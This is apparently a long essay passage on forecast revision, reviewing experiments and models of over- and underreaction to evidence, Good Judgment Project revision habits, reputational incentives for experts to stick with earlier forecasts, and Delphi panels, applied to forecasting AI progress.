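People also pay too much attention to how striking a sample looks and too little to its size. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and we want to know which. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) recounts that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found people more impressed by 4 heads in 5 tosses than by 32 heads in 60. But the longer sample is stronger evidence, because heads lead by four in it and by three in the shorter one. The correct probabilities that the coin favours heads are 97% for the longer sample and 93% for the shorter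 one.

### Detecting that something has changed

Forecasters of AI often have to decide whether a surprising result is a fluke or a sign that progress has sped up. Massey and Wu studied a simplified version of this problem. Their subjects watched a computer draw coloured balls, at first from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, the subjects gave the probability that the computer had switched, and they earned more for more accurate answers.

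The right response to a blue ball depends on how different the urns are and how often switches occur. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives an example in which the first two balls are both blue. If the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that a switch has happened is 17%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the probability is 92%. Someone who answered 60% both times would overreact in the first case and underreact in the second.

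Massey and Wu expected these errors because they thought people would focus on the balls and neglect the system that produced them. In their first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The researchers combined three pairs of urns with four switching probabilities, from 2% to 20%, and showed the settings on the screen throughout. They compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule required given the person's previous answer, so an error in one answer was not counted again in the next.

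After a blue ball, the median revision was 8.4 points upward, when it should have been 15.8. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations. Their shortfall in points was larger when the urns were very different and switches were common (11.6 instead of 23.1) than when the urns were similar and switches were rare (2.2 instead of 5.6). But as a share of the correct revision, the shortfall was no larger in the first case, so these medians alone are weak support for the theory.

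A statistical model of all the answers better supports the claim that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. When the urns were similar, each ball had a true likelihood ratio of 1.5, but people answered as if it were about 2.1. When the urns were very different, the true ratio was 9, but people answered as if it were about 5.6.

In their second study, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, whatever the urns and switching probability. This prevented random errors from pushing answers in different directions under different settings. The 32 students still tended to answer too high when the urns were similar and switches were rare, and too low when the urns were very different and switches were common.

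A third study paid 50 students nine cents for each correct prediction of the next ball's colour. They should have started predicting blue once a switch to mostly blue balls was more likely than not. On average, they started too early when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, at a true switch probability of 11%, and too late when switches were common and the balls informative, at 90%.

Practice only slightly weakened the pattern of errors. Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 sequences each, with the same urns and switching probability throughout, and told them after each sequence when the switch had happened. Some groups with very different urns improved, while others didn't. A forecaster of AI has a harder task than these students, because nobody tells her how often the pace of progress changes or how reliably a benchmark result would reveal a change.

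### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Conservatism is well documented, but mostly for fairly strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) cites a survey of 21 papers on experiments with two bags or urns. When those experiments gave people a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio was always at least 1.5. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that people would overreact to much weaker evidence.

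The researchers recruited 500 people online and showed them a card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. They varied the imbalance so that a card's likelihood ratio ranged from barely above 1 to about 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to calculate.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong, where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Their fitted curve is

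Perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76.

The following table applies this curve to someone who starts at 30%.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Forecast on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 56% | 52% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% |

The overreaction to weak evidence is small here, a move of 3.2 points instead of 2.0, but someone who follows the news every day could repeat it hundreds of times. In the first experiment, the starting probability was always 50%. A second experiment, with another 500 people and starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%, gave the same pattern.

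Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. On this account, people shift their estimates toward a typical strength, so they overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. As the explanation predicts, people whose answers were more erratic made larger errors, and errors shrank with practice.

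The pattern also appears in sports and financial markets. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans how the chance of winning changed after a made or missed shot, and compared their answers with estimates based on past games. The fans overreacted early in the game, when one basket matters little, and underreacted near the end. Prices in betting markets moved too much early in sporting events and too little late. Prices of stock-index options, which are bets on the future level of the stock market, implied too much movement months before the options expired, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks.

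If AI forecasters behave similarly, they will tend to overreact to this month's results when forecasting 2040 and underreact when a question is almost settled. But this explanation depends on people noticing the evidence and knowing which way it points. When the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay too close to their earlier beliefs. Forecasters may well disagree about what a benchmark result implies for jobs or public safety, so the card experiments are a better guide to forecasts of the next benchmark score than to forecasts of AI's effects on society.

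### How an early edge shrinks

The best forecaster's lead should usually shrink when new public evidence arrives, even if everyone responds to it perfectly. Suppose Ana and Ben are each estimating next year's top score on a benchmark. Ana is typically off by 10 percentage points and Ben by 20, so if we measure errors in units of ten points, their error variances (average squared errors) are 1 and 4. A public result then gives them both a new estimate of the same score, with an error variance of 1.

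The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. Ana's own estimate is as good as the public one, so she averages them equally. Ben's is only a quarter as good, so he gives it a weight of one-fifth and the public estimate four-fifths. With an original error variance of v and a public estimate of variance s, the new variance is

1 ÷ (1/v + 1/s) = vs/(v + s).

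Ana's error variance ends at 0.5 and Ben's at 0.8. Both have become more accurate, but Ben has gained far more because the public estimate was much better than his own. His error variance used to be four times Ana's and is now 1.6 times hers.

After the news, Ana is also less likely to be closer to the truth than Ben on any one question. If their errors follow a bell curve and their original errors were unrelated, her chance of being closer falls from 70% to 59%, partly because both forecasts now share whatever error the public estimate contains.

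Now suppose Ana is overconfident and treats her original error variance as 0.1 instead of 1. She gives the public estimate a weight of only 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. Her actual error variance becomes

(10/11)² × 1 + (1/11)² × 1 = 0.83.

That is better than the 1 she started with but slightly worse than Ben's 0.8, so she has lost her lead even though she knew more than he did at the start.

| | Ana's error variance | Ben's error variance |
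|---|---|---|
| Before the public result | 1 | 4 |
| Both weight it correctly | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ana treats her own variance as 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.8 |

Ana stays ahead as long as she gives the public estimate a weight between about 11% and 89%, so only a large mistake would reverse the ranking. Her weight would fall below that range only if she thought her typical error was about a third of its actual size. Giving the public estimate too much weight is just as harmful, because if she abandons her own estimate altogether, her error variance returns to 1.

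How much of Ana's lead remains also depends on how accurate the public estimate is. If that estimate has an error variance of 10, Ana's error variance ends at 0.91 and Ben's at 2.86, so she keeps most of her advantage. If it has an error variance of 0.1, theirs end at 0.091 and 0.098, and they are almost equally accurate.

These calculations assume that none of the estimates is systematically too high or too low, and that the error in the public estimate is unrelated to Ana's and Ben's original errors. If the same misleading news report influenced all three, combining them would help less. The calculations also assume that the public result measures the quantity they are forecasting, and that Ben knows how unreliable his own estimate was. If he is overconfident too, he won't catch up as quickly.

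Most importantly, the example assumes that Ana and Ben get the same information from the public result. In practice, the better forecaster may also be better at interpreting news. If Ana could get an estimate with an error variance of 0.5 from the result, and Ben one with an error variance of 2, her final error variance would be 0.33 and his would be 1.33. His would still be four times hers, as it was before the news.

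## How accurate forecasters revised in geopolitical tournaments

The Good Judgment Project kept every forecast its members made, so researchers can see how its accurate forecasters revised their estimates. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used four seasons of these records to find which revision habits are associated with accuracy.

### Three habits of revision

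The researchers studied 515 people who worked alone, couldn't see anyone else's forecasts and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The researchers scored these forecasters on 481 questions, half of which stayed open for 81 days or less. The average person tried 113 questions and revised their forecast on 43 of them.

The researchers measured how often each forecaster revised, how far she moved each time and how often she confirmed her estimate by re-entering it. In their example, a forecaster estimates the chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She starts at 25%, later re-enters 25%, rises to 45% and then drops to 9%. Her frequency is three, because the researchers count the first forecast and both revisions but not the confirmation. Her revisions are 20 and 36 percentage points, for an average of 28. One of her four entries is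 a confirmation, so her confirmation rate is 25%. Across the whole sample, people averaged 2.0 forecasts per question and 20 points per revision, and 19% of their entries were confirmations.

On any one question, a large revision and a poor score often both come from a bad first forecast. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen will need a large revision to get near zero, and that first forecast will already have hurt her score. The researchers therefore split each person's questions randomly into two halves, measured her habits on one half and compared them with her accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

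People's accuracy correlated at 0.75 between the two halves. Their habits were even more stable, at 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for revision size. Both halves covered the same seasons, so these figures don't show how well accuracy lasts from year to year. Researchers can observe habits before any question closes, which Atanasov and colleagues think would help when the answers are years away.

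The table below shows their model's predicted Brier scores for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. The predicted score for someone average on all three is 0.36.

| Habit | Low value | Brier score | High value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average revision size | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
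| Share of confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Among people who revise equally often, those who confirm more are slightly less accurate. The overall correlation between confirming and accuracy is close to zero, but it hides this difference because people who revise often also confirm often.

The size and frequency of a forecaster's revisions are most useful for predicting accuracy when the forecaster has no track record. Once the researchers added each person's past accuracy to the model, the association between revision size and accuracy shrank by about three-quarters, and the association between revision frequency and accuracy shrank by about half.

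### Starting well and improving

Most people who made small revisions had good first forecasts. People who revised frequently started no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much better. The next table gives the improvement in accuracy, in standard deviations of the scores on a question, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in each habit.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
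|---|---|---|
| Smaller revisions | 0.12 better | 0.04 better |
| More frequent revisions | no clear difference | 0.18 better |
| Fewer confirmations | 0.03 better | 0.05 better |

Making accurate first forecasts and improving them later are partly separate abilities. People who made small revisions scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, such as abstract puzzles and number problems, but they didn't know more about politics or click on more news links. Frequent revisers knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness, logged in more and clicked on more news links, but their fluid intelligence was no higher. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that how often people revise reflects how much information they take in, and that the size of their revisions reflects how well they process it.

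People who keep revising have more accurate last forecasts partly because they usually make them later. When the researchers scored each forecast separately and adjusted for how much of the question's open period had passed, the half of the sample that revised more often was still more accurate, by about 0.1 standard deviations. By comparison, forecasts improved by about 0.7 standard deviations between a question's opening and its close.

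The benefit of a good start also faded while a question was open. In the first third of that time, people who made small revisions were clearly more accurate. By the last third, revision size no longer predicted accuracy, and how often people revised predicted it better than before. We would expect this if public information lets people who started badly catch up, as Ben did with Ana.

### Four groups of forecasters

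Atanasov and colleagues also split the sample at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median revision size (19 points). They again scored people on different questions from the ones used to classify them.

| Revisions | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
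| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Apart from rounding, each Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions (0.583) plus calibration error minus discrimination. The best group beat the worst by 0.140, and 0.119 of that came from discrimination, so its advantage was mainly in telling which events would happen.

People who made large, frequent revisions did about as well as those who made small, infrequent ones. Forecasters who start with a poor estimate but keep returning to the question can apparently catch up with those who start with a good estimate and leave it alone.

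The 175 superforecasters in the study revised more often and in smaller steps than the main sample. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points. But they had all been trained and worked in teams, so their teammates may have prompted some of the revisions. Among superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions were again more accurate. The link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that each additional revision may help less than the one before.

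Small revisions can add up to a large change. On these averages, a superforecaster made about four revisions per question, totaling 45 points, while an ordinary forecaster made one revision of 20 points.

### How people can react too little and move too much

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people revised too little by making every revision up to 30% larger or smaller and scoring the forecast each person would have ended with. The forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to 4% with revisions 30% larger, or to 39% and then 14% with revisions 30% smaller. If Assad stayed in power, her actual last forecast of 9% would score 0.016, compared with 0.004 for the larger revisions and 0.038 for the smaller ones.

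In this simulation, 65% of people would have scored better with larger revisions, 25% with smaller ones, and 10% with neither. The median person would have done best with revisions 10% larger. But making everyone's revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, and making them 30% smaller worsened it by about 4%. Choosing the right people mattered far more, since those who made small revisions had an average Brier score of 0.22 and those who made large ones had 0.29 (lower is better).

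The same researchers also applied the movement test, comparing how much each person's forecasts moved with that person's uncertainty at the start, and found too much movement. The average excess was 0.074 for people who made large revisions. It was only 0.006 for people who made small ones, and that excess could have been due to chance. For comparison, a forecast of 30% has a starting uncertainty of 0.21.

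These results are compatible because a forecaster can underreact overall and still move too much. The simulation scores only her last forecast, so only her net change from her first forecast matters, whereas the movement test counts every revision.

Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and then to 45%, and the event happens. If each revision had been 30% larger, she would have finished at 49.5% and improved her final Brier score from 0.61 to 0.51. But her movement, the sum of her squared revisions, was already 0.20, and she was less certain at 45% than she had been at 30%. She revised too much along the way but still finished too close to her first forecast.

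Zigzags like this can't be the whole explanation, because the average person made only one revision per question. Overconfident first forecasts could also produce both results. Imagine someone who gives 10% to events that actually happen 30% of the time and never revises. Her starting uncertainty is 0.09. The test's benchmark assumes that every forecast finally reaches 0% or 100%, so the jump to the right answer counts as movement too. On average, that jump adds

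0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

The test would therefore show far too much movement, even though she hadn't reacted to any news. If she had revised a little toward 30%, the simulation would have indicated that she should revise further.

### Why small revisions are a poor rule to follow

In the simulation, shrinking everyone's revisions made their forecasts less accurate. People who start close to the right probability usually have little to correct, but someone who is at 80% when news makes the event almost impossible should drop nearly 80 points at once, however accurate she has been before.

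Atanasov and colleagues also report a randomised experiment in which the project gave about half its forecasters an hour of training. The training covered finding out how often similar events had happened, combining several sources and revising when new information arrived, and it improved accuracy by 8% to 10% over a season. Trained forecasters made revisions 12% smaller than untrained ones, although nobody had told them to make small revisions.

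The researchers calculate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, and they describe this as a causal effect. The experiment can't establish that, because they randomised the training but not the size of people's revisions. If the training taught someone to start at 10% instead of 40% on an unlikely event, her better start would improve her score and also lead to smaller revisions, because she would have less to correct later. The simulation supports this explanation.

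### Does confidence keep pace with accuracy?

Forecasters usually become more confident as a question nears its close, which is a problem only if their confidence grows faster than their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined almost 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 344 questions over three years. They left out the superforecasters. They defined confidence as the probability a person gave to the answer they thought most likely, and accuracy as how often that answer was right.

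Forecasters' average confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month to 76.4% in the last month of the third year, while their accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. Some of this increase came from changes in the questions, so Moore and colleagues also tracked confidence and accuracy over the life of each question. Both again rose at about the same rate, with confidence always slightly higher than accuracy.

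The worst errors came from forecasts above 95% made soon after a question opened. When forecasters said 100%, they were right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they said 95%. People who start with such a confident forecast often have to make a large revision later, so these results fit the idea that overconfident first forecasts produce some of the excess movement.

Forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one, but training cut overconfidence among people who worked alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question predicted their accuracy poorly.

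These findings suggest that most people's confidence grew at about the right rate as information came in. But they are averages across thousands of people, so they don't show whether the early leaders stayed ahead.

### Revised forecasts against first forecasts on the same day

*Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) compared first forecasts with revisions more directly, using data from a later contest. It analysed 25 questions that 2,274 people answered on Good Judgment Open between February and September 2021. Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc, which runs the site. The company held the contest to mark the publication of a book on rethinking one's beliefs, and it sent participants weekly tips that encouraged them to revise. It therefore had an interest in finding that revision helps.

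People who made a single forecast on a question had an average Brier score of 0.46, compared with 0.33 for people who made two. Because revisions come later, Karvetski then compared first forecasts with revisions by other people on the same question on the same day. The first forecasts averaged 0.362 and the revisions 0.278. When he included only people who had recently joined the site, the averages were 0.367 and 0.220.

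Comparing forecasts from the same day ensures that everyone could have seen the same news. But people chose whether to revise, and even among newcomers, those who return to a question are probably more diligent than those who don't. In the Good Judgment Project, frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than other people's, so the newcomers who returned may differ from the rest more in effort than in talent. Either way, the gap between 0.367 and 0.220 doesn't measure how much the people who never came back would have gained by revising.

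Karvetski also compared 1,921 first forecasts with the same person's next forecast within 30 days. Forecasts improved most when people revised them on the same day. Judging by their comments, some people had misunderstood the question or entered the wrong number, and others had read other forecasters' opinions or done more research. A first forecast is sometimes only a rough draft, and correcting it shows little about how well a person responds to news.

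### When news comes in large steps

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common. Much of the information in the project was subtle, such as a change in public mood or a new economic figure. By contrast, a single event in a sports match can change the odds sharply, and the public learns about a drug trial in a few highly informative steps. A major benchmark result can resemble a drug trial's outcome because it may change many forecasts at once.

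The researchers doubt that slow-moving politics explains their findings, because the tournament also covered sudden events, including the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. But 77% of the questions they could classify ended with the status quo. On such questions, someone who starts at a 15% chance of change and drifts down to 2% makes small revisions and gets an excellent score. If the change happens, a good forecaster may have to revise by much more.

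The researchers separated questions about events that could have happened by a deadline but didn't from all the others. In the first group, smaller revisions clearly predicted better accuracy. In the second, that association was only a third as strong and could have been chance. Frequent revision predicted accuracy almost as strongly in the second group as in the first. Only 165 people had answered enough questions in the second group to be included, and some of those questions, such as open election contests, had no status quo. Still, when something changes, frequent revision looks like a more dependable sign of skill than small revisions.

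### Do the leaders stay ahead through a shock?

Few studies have directly tested whether the people who were most accurate before a sudden shock are still the most accurate after it. The closest evidence comes from *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2024), which studied a panel of economists that the European Central Bank surveys every quarter about growth, inflation and unemployment. The study used surveys from 1999 to 2018, which include the 2008 financial crisis, and kept only people who had made at least 50 forecasts of the same quantity. That left 21 to 34 economists, depending on the quantity.

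For each economist, they estimated a straight line:

Her expected error = a + b × the panel's average error.

A large average error across the panel indicates a period that was hard to forecast. Suppose Eva has a = −0.2 and b = 1.3, while Finn has a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. In an easier period, when the panel misses by 0.5 percentage points on average, Eva should be more accurate, missing by 0.45 points to Finn's 0.6. In a harder period, when the panel misses by 2 points, Finn should be more accurate, missing by 1.8 points to Eva's 2.4.

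Rich and Tracy ranked 33 economists by their predicted accuracy in forecasting growth one year ahead. Most resembled either Eva or Finn, and few were better than average in all conditions. A few kept about the same rank at every level of difficulty, but most rose or fell as conditions became harder, some dramatically. If this is right, a ranking from calm years is a poor guide to who will forecast well in a crisis.

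Estimation error could create some of this pattern. If chance makes the estimate of b too high, the estimate of a will usually be too low, so even equally skilled economists would tend to look like Eva or Finn. Rich and Tracy find differences too large to be chance for nearly every quantity, but their test doesn't show that people swapped ranks. Comparing the same person across growth, inflation and unemployment gives better support. When economists gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, 19 of 23 mostly showed the same pattern across these quantities, but only about a third did when they gave single numbers.

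The study also provides little evidence about revision. The ranks come from the fitted lines, not from comparing people's accuracy before and after 2008. Many of the largest errors were in forecasts economists made before the crisis began, so someone who was always pessimistic would have looked accurate when growth collapsed, even if she was slow to respond to the news.

The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test, because it affected every economist and epidemic forecaster at about the same time. But researchers have mostly used it to study other questions. *Economic forecasting in a pandemic* (Chow and Choy, 2022) measured the errors of professional economists in Singapore as a group, so it doesn't show which of them coped best. Their typical error when forecasting growth one year ahead was 3.3 percentage points in normal times, 5.0 during the 2008–09 crisis and 3.4 during the pandemic.

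Research on epidemic forecasts mostly compares models and the teams that run them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 24 teams. Their forecasts were generally least accurate when case numbers were changing quickly. In the growth phases of three major waves, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

The most accurate model also changed between waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that Columbia_UNC-SurvCon did best in the first wave, with an average error of 14%, and IQVIA_ACOE-STAN did best in the second, with 5%. This is weak evidence that skill didn't last, because luck can easily change which model comes first, and models may respond to a shock quite differently from people.

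Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, followed individual US economists through the pandemic. Each had answered at least 20 surveys before 2020 and at least four between 2020 and 2022. He used each economist's earlier forecasts to estimate the relationship they seemed to assume between inflation and unemployment, then checked whether they kept to it.

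During the pandemic, the typical economist's forecasts of current-quarter inflation departed from the relationship her earlier forecasts had followed by 1.6 times the usual amount, compared with 0.7 times in 2017–19. For inflation three quarters ahead, the figures were 1.4 and 0.9. Economists whose earlier forecasts had fitted the relationship closely also tended to stay closer to it in the pandemic. So economists changed their short-run forecasts considerably, but many seem to have kept part of their old approach. Clements measured how consistent their methods were, so the results don't show whether the most accurate economists before 2020 were still the most accurate afterwards.

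## How reputation and other people's forecasts affect revision

A forecaster may repeat her old forecast in public even after she sees that the evidence has turned against it, because changing it would suggest that she was wrong the first time. Economists who keep to an old approach after a shock may be doing this, or they may be slow to learn. We can't learn much about this from the revision habits of the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, since the project scored them on accuracy and they couldn't see anyone else's forecasts.

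### Why changing one's mind can look like incompetence

Economists have mostly studied this problem with mathematical models in which an expert's future pay depends on how able she seems. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to seem well informed usually has a reason not to report exactly what she has learned, even if her audience will later find out the truth.

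Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, considers an expert, such as a consultant, who tells a client whether a project will be profitable, then receives better evidence and reports again. Only the expert knows whether she is more or less able. After the client decides, everyone learns the truth and reassesses her ability.

If all consultants reported honestly, those who were right both times would have the best reputation, followed by those who went from wrong to right, those who went from right to wrong, and those who were wrong both times. A consultant who changes her mind and ends up right therefore looks worse than one who was right from the start. When her new evidence contradicts her first report, she may repeat that report anyway, gambling that it was right.

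In one of Li's examples, one consultant in a thousand is able. An able consultant's early evidence is right 95% of the time, and her later evidence is always right. A less able consultant's early evidence is right half the time, and her later evidence 90% of the time. Li finds that a less able consultant whose later evidence contradicts her early evidence still repeats her first report half the time.

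She does this because being right twice would give her a better reputation than going from wrong to right. By Li's formulas, the client would see a 0.20% chance that she is able in the first case and a 0.022% chance in the second. Repeating her forecast gives her one chance in ten of the better reputation, and revising it gives her nine chances in ten of the worse one, so the two choices are equally attractive. If less able consultants repeated more often, being right twice would be weaker evidence of ability, and they would prefer to revise.

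An able consultant follows her new evidence because she trusts it much more than her old evidence. If she repeated her first report, she would probably be wrong twice, which is the worst result for her reputation.

This pattern depends on able consultants having fairly accurate early evidence, and on their evidence improving faster than that of less able consultants. If everyone's early evidence is poor, changing one's mind is not embarrassing, and both types report honestly. If the less able consultants' evidence improves faster, the able ones can be more tempted to repeat their first report. The less able then have to copy them, which makes everyone's second report useless.

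A change of mind can even be a sign of ability. Suppose an able consultant's evidence is 80% accurate at first and 95% accurate later. Her two pieces of evidence will agree 77% of the time, and so will her two reports. If a less able consultant's early evidence is worthless, her two pieces will agree only half the time. But if she also repeats her first report in more than 54% of the cases where the evidence conflicts, she will be consistent more often than the able consultant. Li finds that this happens when pay rises steeply with reputation, as it might when a wrong decision would be catastrophic, because steep rewards encourage less able consultants to gamble. In more routine work, and whenever experts don't know their own ability, consistency makes a better impression.

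Real forecasts don't clearly show that experts revise too little. Li cites a study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann in which professional forecasters of US Treasury bill rates revised too much, and those who made large revisions also made larger errors. Li points out that completely honest reporting could produce the same link if able experts were rare. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters showed a similar link, though the project gave them little reason to protect a reputation for consistency.

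A client could remove a consultant's temptation to repeat an early report by asking only for a final one, but the client would lose whatever the early evidence showed. Asking for both reports at the end wouldn't recover that information, because a consultant who already has all the evidence would give the final answer twice. To learn what an expert believed before new evidence arrived, the client has to record the expert's answer beforehand.

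### How a colleague's agreement can block a revision

Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, adds a colleague to this problem. His results are all theorems and calculations, with no data from real forecasters. The model has two experts, whom we can call Mia and Leo, and it runs as follows:

1. An organiser announces how often Mia will see Leo's first report if it agrees with hers, and how often if it disagrees. Leo will not see Mia's.
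2. Mia and Leo each receive private evidence about a yes-or-no question and submit a report, which the organiser locks.
3. Each receives a second piece of private evidence. Mia also either sees Leo's first report or hears nothing.
4. Both submit a final report.
5. A decision maker sees all four reports and the organiser's message to Mia, then acts. Afterwards the truth comes out, and each expert's pay is the probability that he or she is able, judging by the reports and the truth.

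As in Li's model, each expert knows whether he or she is able. What matters when two pieces of evidence conflict is how much more an expert trusts the new one. Lukyanov measures this by the relative learning rate. If the first piece of evidence is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂,

Relative learning rate = [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)].

In his main example, an able expert's evidence is right 82.5% of the time at first and 95% later, which gives a rate of 4.0. A less able expert's evidence is right 55% of the time at first and 62.5% later, which gives a rate of 1.4. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, these rates are also the odds that the new evidence is right when it conflicts with the old. The able expert should therefore give her new evidence an 80% chance of being right, and the less able expert should give hers 58%.

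The model requires able experts to have the higher rate. Both types face the same rewards for repeating and revising, so an able expert will be more willing to revise only if she has more confidence in her new evidence, relative to her old evidence, than a less able expert does. Being more accurate at both stages isn't enough. Suppose an able expert's evidence goes from 90% to 92% accurate and a less able expert's goes from 55% to 70%. If the old and new evidence conflict, the new evidence has a 56% chance of being right for the able expert and a 66% chance for the less able one, so the less able expert has more reason to revise.

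In the illustration, 40% of experts are able, so Leo's first report is right 66% of the time. If Leo agrees with Mia, the odds that her first report is right nearly double. The table shows how Leo's agreement affects Mia when she is less able and her two pieces of evidence conflict.

| What Mia learns about Leo | Chance her first report is right | How often she repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the organiser keeps all reports secret | 42% | 22% |
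| He agreed | 59% | 54% |
| He disagreed | 27% | Never |
| Nothing, under the selective rule described below | 34% | Never |

If less able experts never repeated a first report that new evidence contradicted, being right twice would be so impressive that a less able Mia would want to repeat hers whenever it had more than a 34% chance of being right. Under complete secrecy it has a 42% chance, so she sometimes repeats it, and she does so much more often when Leo agrees with it. An able Mia follows her new evidence even when Leo agrees with her first report, because that report then has only a 33% chance of being right.

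Under the rule that produces the most correct decisions, the organiser shows Mia 71% of Leo's agreements and none of his disagreements. Hearing nothing gives her reason to suspect that he disagreed, but she can't be sure. She would hear nothing 53% of the time if her first report were right and 76% of the time if it were wrong. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the chance that her first report is right to 34%, which is just low enough to make her follow her new evidence.

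Showing the forecaster more agreements would only encourage her to repeat her estimate more often, since she already revises it whenever she hears nothing. If the organiser showed her every agreement, she would know that silence meant disagreement, so the result would be the same as showing her everything.

In this illustration, the decision maker is right 778 times in a thousand under complete secrecy, 789 times when Mia always sees Leo's report, and 792 times under the selective rule. An organiser who consults two colleagues wouldn't need to withhold agreements at random. He could tell Mia only when both agree with her, which Lukyanov calculates would produce at least 1.9 more correct decisions per thousand than showing her both reports.

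Mia's choice to repeat her report after Leo agrees is reasonable, because the report has a 59% chance of being right. But the decision maker will see Leo's report anyway, and by repeating hers Mia hides what her new evidence showed. Experts can hide evidence this way even when they don't care about their reputations. If they care only about whether their own final answers are right, complete secrecy produces more correct decisions than selective feedback or full disclosure. If they receive a small bonus for accuracy on top of the reputational reward, selective feedback still does better than complete secrecy or full disclosure.

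Keeping all feedback secret can also work better than the selective rule when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose missing a real event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The decision maker should then act unless both experts answer "no" both times. If Mia and Leo both start with "no" and Mia, when she is the less able type, then gets evidence for "yes", she repeats "no" 38% of the time under the selective rule and 22% under secrecy. The extra repetition leads the decision maker to miss more real events under the selective rule than under secrecy.

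These results apply to one kind of equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by acting differently. In another equilibrium of the same model, everyone assumes that only less able experts change their minds, so no expert does, and feedback makes no difference. In Lukyanov's illustration, a reward for accuracy is certain to end this equilibrium only if it exceeds about a fifth of the largest possible reputational reward.

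The model also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent and that they answer only yes or no. Many AI forecasters read the same benchmark results and report probabilities, so applying the 71% rule to an AI panel would be a mistake. In the model, the truth is also known before anyone judges the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Until more forecasts resolve, AI experts may have to build their reputations partly on seeming consistent.

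### Do accurate people move less when they see other answers?

Experiments on groups can show how people respond to one another's estimates. Many use the Delphi method, in which anonymous panelists give estimates over a series of rounds and an organiser controls what they learn about one another's answers (Rowe and Wright, 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*). The group's forecast is the average of the estimates in the last round.

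One explanation for why Delphi might work, the theory of errors, is that less accurate panelists move toward the group's answer while more accurate ones keep their original forecasts. Suppose four people forecast a benchmark score at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and each then sees the group's average of 75%. The actual score turns out to be 60%.

| Who moves halfway to the average | New forecasts | New average |
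|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.5%, 82.5% | 75% |
| Everyone except the most accurate | 60%, 72.5%, 77.5%, 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Everyone except the least accurate | 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.5%, 90% | 76.9% |

When forecasters revise toward their group's average, the average stays the same if they are all equally willing to move. If some move less than others, the average shifts toward their estimates, so it becomes more accurate only if those estimates tend to be on the same side of it as the true value. If each forecaster gives some weight to her original estimate and the rest to the average, the average changes by the covariance between those weights and the original estimates.

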